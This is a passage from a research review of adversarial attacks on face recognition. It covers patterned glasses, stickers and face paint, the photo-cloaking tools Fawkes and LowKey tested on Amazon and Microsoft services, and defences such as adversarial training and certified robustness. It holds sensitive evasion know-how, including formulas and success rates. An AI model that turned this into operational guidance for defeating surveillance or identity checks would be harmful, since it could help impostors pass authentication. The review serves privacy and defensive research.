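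Some of the gap between simulation and reality comes from the photographs. The simulations used pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, where two pictures of one person can differ in age, lighting and camera. The volunteers sat for all their pictures on one day in good, even light, and the researchers set each model's threshold using the volunteers' unpainted faces. The paint moved similarities towards the threshold, but often not across it. The same paint would probably work better against a stored photograph from years earlier, or against a stricter threshold for a large gallery. Several volunteers reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore a computed pattern, which fits this explanation but is only anecdotal.

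### The pattern or the covering?

Any of these items might work simply by covering part of the face, and FACESEC's experiments with simulated accessories did not settle whether they do. Some of the researchers tested plain or random versions of their items for comparison.

The eyeglass research made this comparison only digitally. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), an earlier version of the 2019 paper, reports that when the researchers added realistic glasses with no computed attack, a 10-person VGG network gave the wrong name 8% of the time and a 143-person network did so 27% of the time. The researchers suspected that these errors arose because some people never wore glasses in the training photographs. Adding pictures with glasses to the training set cut both rates to 5% or less, but two OpenFace networks still failed 14% and 22% of the time after similar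 training. The networks in the 2016 trial had no such extra training, so plain glasses could account for a noticeable part of the dodging there, although hardly for rates of 80–100%.

Successful impersonation is usually better evidence than dodging that the pattern on the glasses has an effect, because hiding part of a face seldom makes it resemble one chosen person. In the same digital test, plain glasses made each VGG network mistake the wearer for a randomly chosen victim less than 1% of the time. One result from 2016 may be weaker evidence, because wearer B's victim on the 10-person network was wearer C, the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photographs. Sharif and colleagues believed that the network had learned to associate glasses with C, which would explain why C needed larger frames to dodge it. The same association may have contributed to B's 88% success rate.

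The hat trial has the cleanest physical control. The plain hat already covered everything the sticker would cover, so the further drop in similarity must come from the sticker. But any bright rectangle might have had some effect, so the trial doesn't show that the sticker's pattern had to be computed. Komkov and Petiushko also photographed everyone with a white sticker, but used those pictures only to work out how the sticker sat on the hat. Shen and colleagues compared their stickers with eyeglass frames, which differ in shape, size and position, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the pattern either.

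In the face-paint trial, random paint lowered recognition by about 5 percentage points and the computed chevrons lowered it by 19, so roughly a quarter of the chevrons' effect could come from having a painted face at all. However, the volunteers wore only one random pattern, and the effect varies a lot between patterns. When the researchers overlaid 100 random patterns on photographs, one FaceNet model recognised people 84% of the time on average, but only 27% with the worst pattern. Trying many random designs and keeping the best would have been a strong attack on that model without any gradients. On the three transformers, and on the 50-layer and 100-layer residual networks trained on real photographs, no random pattern brought recognition below 96%, so the optimisation clearly helped against those models. For two other 50-layer networks, trained on synthetic faces, recognition fell to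 76% and 66% with their worst random patterns.

### Many frames and many attempts

The same success rate per photograph can give a wearer very different chances of escaping recognition at a gate, which may take only one picture, and in a street, where a camera may take many and the wearer must evade recognition in all of them. Wearer B dodged the 10-person network in 97.2% of photographs. If a surveillance camera took 30 pictures and the outcomes were independent, the chance of escaping in all of them would be 0.972³⁰, or about 43%. Successive frames are not independent, so the real figure could be much higher.

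An impostor needs to succeed in only one frame, and at 16% per attempt, six independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Sharif and colleagues point out that this rate could be enough if a system allows unlimited attempts. But neither of the two pairs with a 16% success rate passed the confidence threshold in any photograph, so more attempts might not have helped against a system that used a threshold.

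The volunteers in all these trials cooperated by facing the camera or holding set poses, and none were walking through a crowd. The attackers often had full access to the model. The eyeglass and sticker trials tested recognition without a separate check for false faces. Shen and colleagues kept their stickers small partly to get past such a check, but the systems they attacked consisted only of a detector, a recognition model and a classifier. A check that requires the wearer to blink would probably accept a live person in patterned glasses, though one trained to detect paper on skin might not. A human guard would certainly notice a face covered in chevrons.

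## Tests of commercial services and privacy tools

Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent and other companies sell face recognition as an online service. A customer uploads photographs and gets back a similarity score or a list of matches, but can't inspect the detector, the crop or the recognition model. Researchers usually attack these services by transfer, using perturbations computed on other models.

### Transferring attacks to Microsoft and Tencent

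Yang and colleagues computed their landmark-guided attack on ArcFace, CosFace, FaceNet and SphereFace, using face pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and a budget of 8 brightness levels, then submitted the altered images to Microsoft's and Tencent's services. They report success rates against Microsoft's service of 76.7% for dodging and 65.0% for impersonation. Tencent's service was more resistant, but Yang and colleagues still considered it too unreliable for security-critical uses.

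The threshold for each service was the one that worked best on the unaltered pairs, which was 0.326 on Microsoft's scale of 0 to 1 and 51.23 on Tencent's scale of 0 to 100. At those thresholds, Microsoft's service classified 98.8% of unaltered pairs correctly and Tencent's 99.5%, so ordinary mistakes explain very little of the attack's success.

The paper gives no date for these tests but cites research from 2021, so the results probably describe services as they were about five years ago. The researchers had also cropped and aligned the faces before altering them, so each service had to find a face in a picture that contained little else. This probably disturbed the perturbation less than cropping a full photograph would.

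### Two ways to cloak a photograph

People who cloak their photographs also cannot see inside the face recognition system they are trying to fool, and they never learn whether the attack worked. Two free tools, Fawkes and LowKey, were designed to counter different uses of the collected photographs.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, wanted to spoil a model that a company trains on photographs from the web. For each photograph x, the tool takes a picture t of somebody else and looks for an altered version x′ that minimises

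‖f(x′) − f(t)‖,

while keeping the visible difference between x and x′ below a set limit. A model trained on the altered pictures learns to connect the user's name with features that the user's real face doesn't have. When a street camera later captures the real face, the model should give the wrong name.

LowKey assumes that the company trains nothing on its users and just stores their embeddings in a gallery. Cherepanova and colleagues therefore push each photograph's embedding away from where it started, by maximising

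(1/2n) Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′).

The sum runs over n = 4 recognition models, and A is the front end. G blurs the picture, which favours broad changes over fine noise. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look by comparing their features in a network trained on ordinary photographs, and α sets the weight of that difference.

Suppose a new photograph of the user lies 40 degrees from their ordinary pictures, 95 degrees from their cloaked ones, and 80 degrees from the closest stranger. If the database holds only the user's cloaked pictures, a search that always returns the nearest entry will return the stranger. A search that returns only entries within 73 degrees will return nobody. The same shift would also mislead a classifier trained on the cloaked pictures, so either tool can work against either kind of system.

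LowKey computes its changes through the alignment and resizing steps, so it can alter a photograph of any size. Fawkes also finds and aligns faces by default. According to its guide, reproduced in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, researchers should disable alignment for pictures that are already cropped and aligned.

### Cloaked photographs on commercial services

Shan and colleagues reported 100% protection against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. They tested this with photographs of one team member, using 50 for training and 32 for testing. Even if the 32 test photographs were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true protection rate as low as 89%, and the result might not hold for other people.

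Cherepanova and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. They cloaked all the gallery pictures of 100 people and searched for those people with new, unaltered photographs. They added a million pictures of strangers to the gallery when testing Amazon, but not Microsoft, because Microsoft's service updated its model on the gallery and required a name for every face. The table shows how often each service still found the right person.

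| Search result | Unaltered gallery | Fawkes gallery | LowKey gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes did far worse in Cherepanova and colleagues' test than in its developers' own. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the gap to the small gallery in the earlier test, and note that Fawkes's developers mostly used ordinary classifiers instead of networks trained for face recognition. They ran Fawkes at its strongest setting, but used a version from before the major update of April 2021.

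LowKey's success also depended on the pictures. In a second test with full-size photographs of ten people, Amazon ranked the right person among its 50 closest matches in 32.5% of searches, even with LowKey at full strength. Microsoft never ranked the right person first. The researchers think that detection, alignment and rescaling disturb the perturbation more in large pictures. In the small 2026 trial by Parlayıcı and colleagues, attacks computed through alignment did much better on Face++ and Amazon, which also suggests that these preprocessing steps matter.

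Cloaking protected people less when more of their photographs were online. The ten people had 17 gallery pictures each on average, and when the researchers kept only five, Amazon's rate fell from 32.5% to 11%. This is about what we would expect if each cloaked picture independently had a small chance q of being matched to its owner. Solving 1 − (1 − q)¹⁷ = 0.325 gives q = 2.3%, and five pictures would give 1 − 0.977⁵, or 11%. By the same formula, somebody with 100 cloaked photographs would turn up in about 90% of searches. That is a long extrapolation from ten people, but it suggests that posting fewer pictures can matter as much as cloaking them.

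Saving the pictures as JPEG files made little difference, raising Amazon's rate in the larger test from 2.4% to 3.8%. But when the researchers made the changes less visible by raising α from 0.05 to 0.08, Amazon's rate rose to 17.2% and Microsoft's to 5.5%. Cherepanova and colleagues report that Fawkes leaves moustache-like shapes and lines on the nose, while LowKey leaves spots and alters skin texture.

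### What a service's answer leaves unknown

When an attack on a commercial service fails, the researchers can't tell which step stopped it. The detector may have cropped the face differently, the service may have smoothed the picture, or the recognition model may have been robust to the perturbation. Submitting the same picture with slightly different borders could help separate these causes, since a perturbation that depends on one particular crop should succeed with only some of the borders.

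Customers often choose the match threshold, which adds another uncertainty. Cherepanova and colleagues counted how often the right person appeared in a ranked list, so their figures don't measure how often a system with a strict threshold would have reported anyone. The company can also replace its model at any time, so a test from January 2021 may not describe the current service.

Human review can undo most of the protection Fawkes appears to give. Amazon failed to return the right person as the first match in 22.5% of searches with Fawkes, compared with 6.3% for unaltered pictures. But the right person was among 50 candidates 94.9% of the time, almost as often as without Fawkes. An investigator looking through those candidates might still overlook the right person, and none of these tests included an investigator.

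### Training a model against the tool

Someone who has posted a cloaked photograph can't alter the copies that others have already collected, whereas a person wearing adversarial glasses can switch to a new pair when the system changes. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this makes cloaking a losing strategy, because the collector can always adopt a new model after the photograph is posted. A cloak has to defeat every model anyone runs on the picture for as long as the person's face stays recognisable.

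A collector can start by running the tool, which has to be public for people to use it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues applied Fawkes and LowKey to FaceScrub pictures of up to 265 people. They trained a recognition model called WebFace to give the original and cloaked pictures of each person the same name, then discarded the layer that produced the names and kept the part that computes embeddings.

They tested the model on people whose cloaked pictures it had never seen. In each of 20 trials, one person cloaked every picture they had posted. The system then compared new, unaltered photographs with the whole gallery and returned the nearest entry. Before the extra training, WebFace misidentified people who cloaked their pictures 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, it misidentified them no more often than it did the average person. The retrained model also defeated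 the cloaks on a second collection, PubFig.

The experiment also tested the case Fawkes was designed for, in which the collector trains a classifier on cloaked pictures. When the collector trained only the final layer, Fawkes and LowKey caused errors at least 93% of the time. Training on pairs of cloaked and original pictures removed this protection too.

This training is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the perturbations are fixed before it begins. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker can compute a new perturbation against the finished model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested that a tool with secret random settings for each user might prevent a collector from learning its pattern, but nobody had yet designed one.

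A collector can also look for cloaked pictures and discard them. The researchers trained a small network on pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others. It caught 99.8% of the pictures cloaked with either tool at full strength, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. The second figure depends on the share of cloaked pictures in the test, which was half. If one photograph in a thousand on the web is cloaked, the same detector would raise about two false alarms for every correct one. A collector with plenty of pictures could tolerate that. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fear that police could use such a detector to single out people who cloak their photographs. At that error rate, most of the people flagged would not have cloaked theirs.

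### Waiting for a better model

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a collector who knows nothing about cloaking can defeat it by waiting for better recognition models. They tested the tools on seven models that had no special training against them. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the model used to compute its cloaks. The April 2021 version caused errors every time on its own new substitute model and also worked on several older ones, but it failed on MagFace, a recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces.

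The dates give limited support to the claim about waiting. MagFace and CLIP appeared before the new version of Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The results show that the cloaks didn't transfer to some unfamiliar models, which isn't quite the same as becoming weaker over time.

Ordinary training on faces gave CLIP more than 95% accuracy but removed most of its resistance to the cloaks. The researchers recovered much of that resistance by averaging the weights of the two versions, with 60% from the face-trained model and 40% from the original CLIP. The averaged model was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures and made errors on 16% of searches for LowKey users, so LowKey still doubled the error rate. A collector interested only in accuracy would have chosen the face-trained model, which was more vulnerable to the cloaks.

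But a collector can use a more robust model without losing accuracy. The researchers ran MagFace first and used the more robust model only when MagFace's best match was weak, which happened for fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and resisted the cloaks much better.

Their best evidence on whether perturbations still work against later models comes from whole-image classifiers. They computed perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels using four ImageNet classifiers available in 2015, then tested the altered pictures on later ones. The table shows how often seven of the later classifiers chose the correct label.

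| Classifier | Year | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 77% | 11% |
| Dual Path Network-107 | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ResNeSt-101 | 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The old attack generally became weaker, though not steadily, and it still lowered the accuracy of the best of these classifiers by 26 percentage points. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call it nearly ineffective against later models, which seems too strong. But a collector needs only one new model that resists the old cloak, and can keep the pictures until such a model is available.

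The Fawkes paper had already acknowledged that its protection isn't future-proof, and Cherepanova and colleagues had warned that a specially designed system might get around LowKey. An updated tool can protect new photographs but not old ones. In Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' tests, when a user had cloaked half their pictures with the original Fawkes and half with the new version, the new version's own substitute model misidentified the user only 6% of the time, instead of 100%.

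A single uncloaked picture can have a similar effect. Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes kept more than 80% of its protection when some uncloaked pictures leaked, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one was enough to break it. The type of system probably explains much of the difference. A classifier is trained on all of a person's pictures together, so the cloaked ones can outweigh a few uncloaked ones, while a nearest-match search needs only one uncloaked picture. Most people already have at least one online, and someone collecting pictures could use only those posted before the first cloaking tools came out.

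Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used faces that were already cropped and aligned, and turned off face detection in both tools. This favoured the cloaks, because the perturbations didn't have to survive unfamiliar detection and cropping. The collector also had advantages, since the collections were tidy, every picture was correctly labelled and only one person at a time used a cloak. The researchers conclude that people who want protection from these systems need legislation.

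### Clothes sold as protection from cameras

Yaacov (2026), in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?*, an article for the Israeli news site Ynet, describes designers who offer "adversarial clothing" with large, repeating prints meant to confuse computer vision. One of the best-known brands is Urban Privacy, which the designer Nicole Scheller founded in Leipzig in 2017. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing company Vollebak, thinks such clothes are close to becoming mainstream, although his company doesn't make them. Meanwhile, British police are expanding live facial recognition, with plans for permanent cameras on London's Oxford Street.

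According to Yaacov, experts warn that the clothes' effectiveness varies with the surveillance system and the conditions. It also depends on which part of the system the garment is meant to fool.

A print can affect a person detector because the detector uses the whole body. The physical T-shirt tests mentioned earlier showed this effect, at least against an older detector. If a system looks for faces only inside the outlines of people it has found, hiding the body from the person detector could hide the face too. But many systems search the whole picture for faces directly, and the print would not help the wearer against those.

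A print with face-like shapes might also make a face detector report extra faces, which could cause false alarms or waste an operator's time. But in Ibsen and colleagues' trial, printed portraits didn't hide an uncovered, front-facing face from the detectors, so a surveillance system that checks every detected face would still check the real one.

It is much harder to change the embedding with clothes. The usual face crop includes almost none of a shirt or jacket, so the print could change the embedding only by shifting the crop, which is unlikely to make a clear, front-facing photograph unrecognisable. A scarf over the mouth or a hood over the forehead enters the crop, but a plain one might work as well as a printed one. Infrared lights, another of the products in Yaacov's article, could wash out part of the face if they are worn close to it and the camera is sensitive to infrared.

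Some of these products, such as Urban Privacy's OFLAIN pouch, don't target cameras. The pouch surrounds a phone with conductive material to block its signals. This may stop somebody from tracking the phone, but it has no effect on a photograph of the phone's owner.

An unusual print can make a person easier to follow. Oh and colleagues' photo-album tests showed that clothes can identify someone whose head is hidden, at least on the same day. Someone who crosses a city in a one-of-a-kind jacket gives every camera the same cue, and one clear view of their face could then identify them along the whole route.

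In a useful test of these garments, researchers would film the same people in the patterned garment and in a plain one of the same cut, at several distances and with several cameras. They would report separately how often the system found the person, found the face and matched the face to a stored photograph. A shirt that halved the rate of finding the person but left the two face rates unchanged would still leave its wearer exposed to face recognition.

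## Tests of defences that retrain or certify the recognition model

An attacker who accounts for the front end can still defeat an ordinary recognition model, so researchers have tried to make the model itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, they attack the model throughout training and correct it each time. In certification, they prove that no change below a certain size can alter the system's decision.

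### Training on attacked faces

Yang and colleagues write adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over ω, W of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖ηᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(xᵢ + ηᵢ), yᵢ, W ).

Here xᵢ is a training photograph, yᵢ is the name of the person in it, and ηᵢ is the perturbation. The network f has adjustable numbers ω, and W is the final layer that assigns names during training. For each batch of photographs, the program holds the network fixed and runs PGD to find perturbations that raise the loss L as much as possible. It then adjusts ω and W to lower the loss on the perturbed photographs. Yang and colleagues used nine attack steps, so each round of training needs about ten times the usual computation.

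The loss in this formula is based on names, so the attack used in training tries to make the model give a face somebody else's name. A real attacker tries to change the face's distance from a stored photograph, because the finished system compares distances. These goals are similar if the model places each person's photographs close together, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

*StyleAT* trains on similarities directly, using triplets. Let a′ be the attacked version of a photograph, p another photograph of the same person, n a photograph of somebody else, s the cosine similarity and μ a small margin. The loss is

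max( s(a′, n) − s(a′, p) + μ, 0 ).

The result depends on which stranger n the program chooses. Suppose μ is 0.2 and the unattacked photograph has a similarity of 0.7 with p, 0.3 with Anna and 0.2 with Beth. The loss is zero with either stranger. An attack lowers the similarity with p to 0.45 and raises it to 0.40 with Anna and 0.50 with Beth. Anna was the most similar stranger before the attack, but choosing her now gives a loss of 0.15, while choosing Beth gives 0.25. *StyleAT* therefore picks the most similar stranger after the attack.

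A loss of zero would also leave an attack with no gradient to follow. *StyleAT* avoids this by computing its main attack from the similarity between two photographs of the same person, which almost always has a gradient.

### Nine defended face models

Yang and colleagues tested nine defences on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Three change the picture before it reaches an ordinary model, by compressing it as a JPEG, reducing the number of colour levels, or randomly resizing and padding it. The other six use adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. Five of these each use a different loss function, and the sixth uses TRADES, which balances accuracy on ordinary pictures against consistency under attack.

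The table gives the median budget for the basic iterative method, in brightness levels. The last three columns are for the undefended IResNet50 model with the corresponding loss, which is most likely ordinary softmax for PGD training and TRADES.

| Defence | Accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation | Undefended accuracy | Undefended dodging | Undefended impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | – | – | – |
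| Fewer colour levels | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | – | – | – |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | – | – | – |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| PGD training, A-Softmax | 88.9% | 9.88 | 12.69 | 99.6% | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| PGD training, AM-Softmax | 85.0% | 9.88 | 10.64 | 99.2% | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| PGD training, LMCL | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 | 99.7% | 1.78 | 1.09 |
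| PGD training, ArcFace | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 |

Adversarial training raised the median budget needed for a successful attack by a factor of 5.5 to 7 for dodging and 7 to 12 for impersonation. All six medians are above the training budget of 8, so fewer than half of the attacks would succeed at that budget, though the medians don't show the exact share.

The defended models were much less accurate. The best of the six made mistakes on 8.7% of ordinary pairs, compared with 0.4% for its undefended counterpart. Half the test pairs show different people, so if the errors fall equally on both kinds of pair, this model accepts 8.7% of strangers, which is 87 times the false-accept rate that Frontex recommends for border gates. A stricter threshold would lower that rate, but the gate would then reject many more genuine travellers. Part of the lost accuracy could be due to the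 training data, if the undefended models were trained on more of it.

PGD training also gave weaker protection against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which produces a different kind of perturbation by limiting the overall size of the change. It raised the median for dodging from 0.78 to 2.06 levels, a factor of 2.6. JPEG compression gave no clear protection against this attack, with a median of 0.75.

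Random resizing did surprisingly well, with a median of 1.86 under the same attack and almost no loss of accuracy. But random defences can make an attack look weaker than it is, because the gradient for one random resizing may be wrong for the next. An attacker could average the gradient over many resizings, as the makers of adversarial glasses average over head positions.

Training a recognition model against adversarial attacks does little to protect it from ordinary image damage. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested ten defended models on noise, fog, blur and similar problems and found only limited improvements.

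*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) attributes the lost accuracy to distortion of the embedding space. According to the survey, newer methods, such as perturbing the network's weights during training, reduce this loss of accuracy.

### How classifiers compare

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarially trained classifiers, reports accuracy at a fixed budget, usually 8/255 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Yang and colleagues' medians, because the measures differ and because these classifiers are closed-set while the face models are open-set.

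Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) provide a closer comparison in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They trained one network to name ten people from 224×224-pixel face crops and another to name sixteen kinds of traffic sign from 32×32-pixel pictures. They used adversarial training that starts with a budget of 4 brightness levels and then doubles it. The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD.

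| Network | No attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, undefended | 99% | 44% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, trained up to 8 | 96% | 93% | 89% | 69% | 10% |
| Signs, undefended | 99% | 90% | 62% | 25% | 5% |
| Signs, trained up to 8 | 99% | 97% | 94% | 76% | 28% |

Linear interpolation between the columns gives 50% accuracy at a budget of about 1.8 for the undefended face network and about 10.6 for the defended one. Both figures are close to Yang and colleagues' medians for dodging. The gain in robustness was therefore similar, but the ten-person classifier lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy, compared with at least 8 for the matching models.

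The easier task probably explains much of that difference, but the training procedure also matters. When Wu and colleagues trained the same face network at the full budget of 8 from the start, its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell below 70%. A more gradual procedure might also reduce the loss of accuracy in matching models.

The sign network was harder to attack than the face network even before defensive training, and the training did not reduce its accuracy. Cropping can't explain this, because the sign images were cropped too. The two networks also differ in architecture, image size and subject.

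### Training against a damaging rectangle

Training against faint noise gives little protection against glasses and stickers. Wu and colleagues attacked the ten-person network with digital spectacle frames covering 6.5% of the picture. Even the most robust network they had trained against faint noise was right less than 40% of the time under strong attacks.

The size of the change helps to explain this. The largest perturbation that ordinary training prepares a model for changes every pixel value by 8 levels. A patch that changes a tenth of the values by 127.5 levels is about five times as large in the ℓ2 norm, since (127.5/8) × √0.1 ≈ 5.

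Their alternative is defence against occlusion attacks (DOA), which replaces the faint noise in the training formula with a rectangle. For each training picture, the program:

1. slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture in steps of five pixels and finds where it raises the loss most;
2. fixes the rectangle there and uses PGD to compute the most damaging contents for it, changing each value by up to 127.5 levels;
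3. adjusts the network to give the right name anyway.

A rectangle of 100×50 pixels covers a tenth of the crop and has 875 possible positions at that spacing. Testing them all on a picture takes one run of the network per position. A faster version uses the gradient to choose 30 promising positions and tests only those.

The researchers then attacked the networks with square patches of different sizes. The table shows the networks' accuracy on the face pictures, with DOA using the full search.

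| Network | No patch | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Trained against faint noise | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| DOA, 100×50 rectangle | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| DOA, 70×70 rectangle | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |

DOA protected the network almost completely against patches up to one and a half times the size of the rectangle used in training, but its protection dropped quickly against larger ones. It did not reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Training against faint noise made the network more vulnerable to the smallest patch than it was with no defence.

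The results for large patches depend heavily on training details. When trained with the faster search and a 70×70 rectangle, the network kept 92.2% accuracy at a patch size of 20%, compared with 63.2% for the full search. This is odd because the full search should find more damaging positions, and it suggests that repeated training runs might give quite different figures.

The patch attack was also weaker than the one used in training. The researchers computed a single patch from 27 pictures to make the network output one chosen name, then placed it at random positions on other pictures. An attacker who computed a new patch for each face and chose the best position might do more damage than the table shows.

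### The same defence against masks

Tong and colleagues retrained their five closed-set systems with DOA, then tried dodging with the digital glasses, stickers and masks from FACESEC. Masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five systems. On the fifth, FaceNet, the masks' success rate fell from 100% to 24%.

After retraining, the older VGGFace network was right more than 70% of the time against glasses and stickers but remained very vulnerable to masks, whereas FaceNet resisted masks much better than glasses or stickers.

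Adversarial training only corrects mistakes that the training attack causes. Suppose a network adds up evidence from the eyes, nose and mouth, and each normally contributes 3 points towards the right person. If an adversarial rectangle over one feature can turn its contribution into −4, the total is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, and the network still gives the right name. Training against that rectangle would have no mistake to correct. A mask that covers both the nose and mouth could bring the total to 3 − 4 − 4 = −5, and the network would then give the wrong name.

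The item's contents may matter as well as its shape. The training rectangle can contain fine detail, and a network could learn to ignore regions with that kind of texture. FACESEC's mask is made of 128 plain blocks of colour, which may look more like an ordinary object. But neither shape nor contents explains why FaceNet learned to resist the mask better than the glasses. The effect evidently depends on the architecture too, so operators would have to test each combination.

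### Training against changes of age and expression

*StyleAT* extends adversarial training to attacks that make a person look slightly older, turn their head or change their expression. Its attack, BoundStyle, uses the image generator StyleGAN3. It finds the list of numbers from which the generator reproduces a photograph, then adjusts those numbers within a set limit to make the edited face less similar to another photograph of the same person. The attack's calculation includes cropping and alignment.

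BoundStyle runs about 9.5 times faster than DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack of this kind, which makes a shortened version practical to run during training. The researchers also added faint noise to the edited pictures because they found that DiffPrivate relies partly on such noise. JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, made DiffPrivate much less successful.

The researchers retrained two existing face models on 52,269 pairs of photographs. This raised accuracy under BoundStyle by up to 28.6%, while defences designed for other attacks raised it by no more than 6.0%. It also raised accuracy under DiffPrivate, which they had not used in training, by up to 46.3%.

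The larger gain against the unfamiliar attack doesn't necessarily mean that resistance to one kind of edit carries over to another. The training included faint noise, so the models may partly have learned to ignore the noise in DiffPrivate's pictures. The test sets were small, with 216 and 156 pairs, so an accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points. The tests covered only dodging with digital pictures, so the results may not apply to impersonation or to somebody in front of a camera.

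### What a certificate guarantees

Unlike a test, a certificate rules out every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has tried, however much computing power the attacker has. *LipNeXt* (2026), which concerns whole-image classifiers, reports certified robust accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within a given radius would alter the label.

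Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. After a small change to the picture, the distribution of noisy copies still mostly overlaps with the original one, so the majority answer cannot suddenly change.

The standard version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change with an ℓ2 size below

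R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. As *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains, a cautious system assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up. The formula then becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the system abstains if p_A is below one half.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and the leading answer has a probability of at least 99%, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 112×112 colour crop, alters each value by about 0.8 brightness levels. The usual attack budget of 8 levels allows an ℓ2 change of 6.1, more than ten times the radius.

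More noise increases the radius, but only up to a point. The system has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies, so even if 100,000 copies all gave the same answer, a bound with 99.9% confidence would put R at about 3.8σ. Covering an ℓ2 change of 6.1 would then need a σ of 1.6, or about 400 brightness levels, and that much noise would hide the face.

An ℓ2 guarantee also gives little assurance against attacks that use worn items. Wu and colleagues' smoothed face networks kept 83% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of a size that reduced the undefended network to 3%. However, their accuracy fell below 20% under even fairly weak attacks using adversarial spectacle frames.

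### Certificates for matching faces

Counting answers works for a classifier, but an open-set system needs a guarantee about its embeddings. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) averages the embeddings of noisy copies of an image. If each embedding has length 1, changing the image by an ℓ2 distance of ε moves this average by at most about 0.8ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The change cannot alter a matching decision if the average is farther than that from the threshold.

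Another approach builds the limit into the network, so that no noise is necessary. A network is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves farther than its input:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖.

*LipSim* (2023) used a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output changes by no more than its input does, to certify a score for how alike two pictures look. *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the same condition to matching faces.

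Suppose the network is 1-Lipschitz before the system scales the embedding to length 1, and the unscaled embedding has length s. An image change of size ε, smaller than s, is then guaranteed to turn the embedding by at most arcsin(ε/s). In the earlier example with a threshold of 73 degrees, a dodger had to turn it by 33 degrees and an impersonator by 17. The dodger would therefore need an image change of at least s × sin 33°, or 0.54s, and the impersonator one of at least s × sin 17°, or 0.29s.

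If s is 1, these limits correspond to only 0.7 and 0.4 brightness levels when spread evenly over the crop, and if s is 10, to 7 and 4 levels. A training loss that depends only on angles does not reward long embeddings. This may help explain why Paik and colleagues found that networks trained with the usual methods could be certified only against very small perturbations. They proposed another training method that gives larger limits and tested it on a proof-of-concept system.

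These certificates don't cover a picture that differs greatly from the original. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) creates new faces instead of adding faint noise. It tested this attack on two of Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained models and on the certified one. At least one of the three was vulnerable, but other adversarially trained models withstood it.

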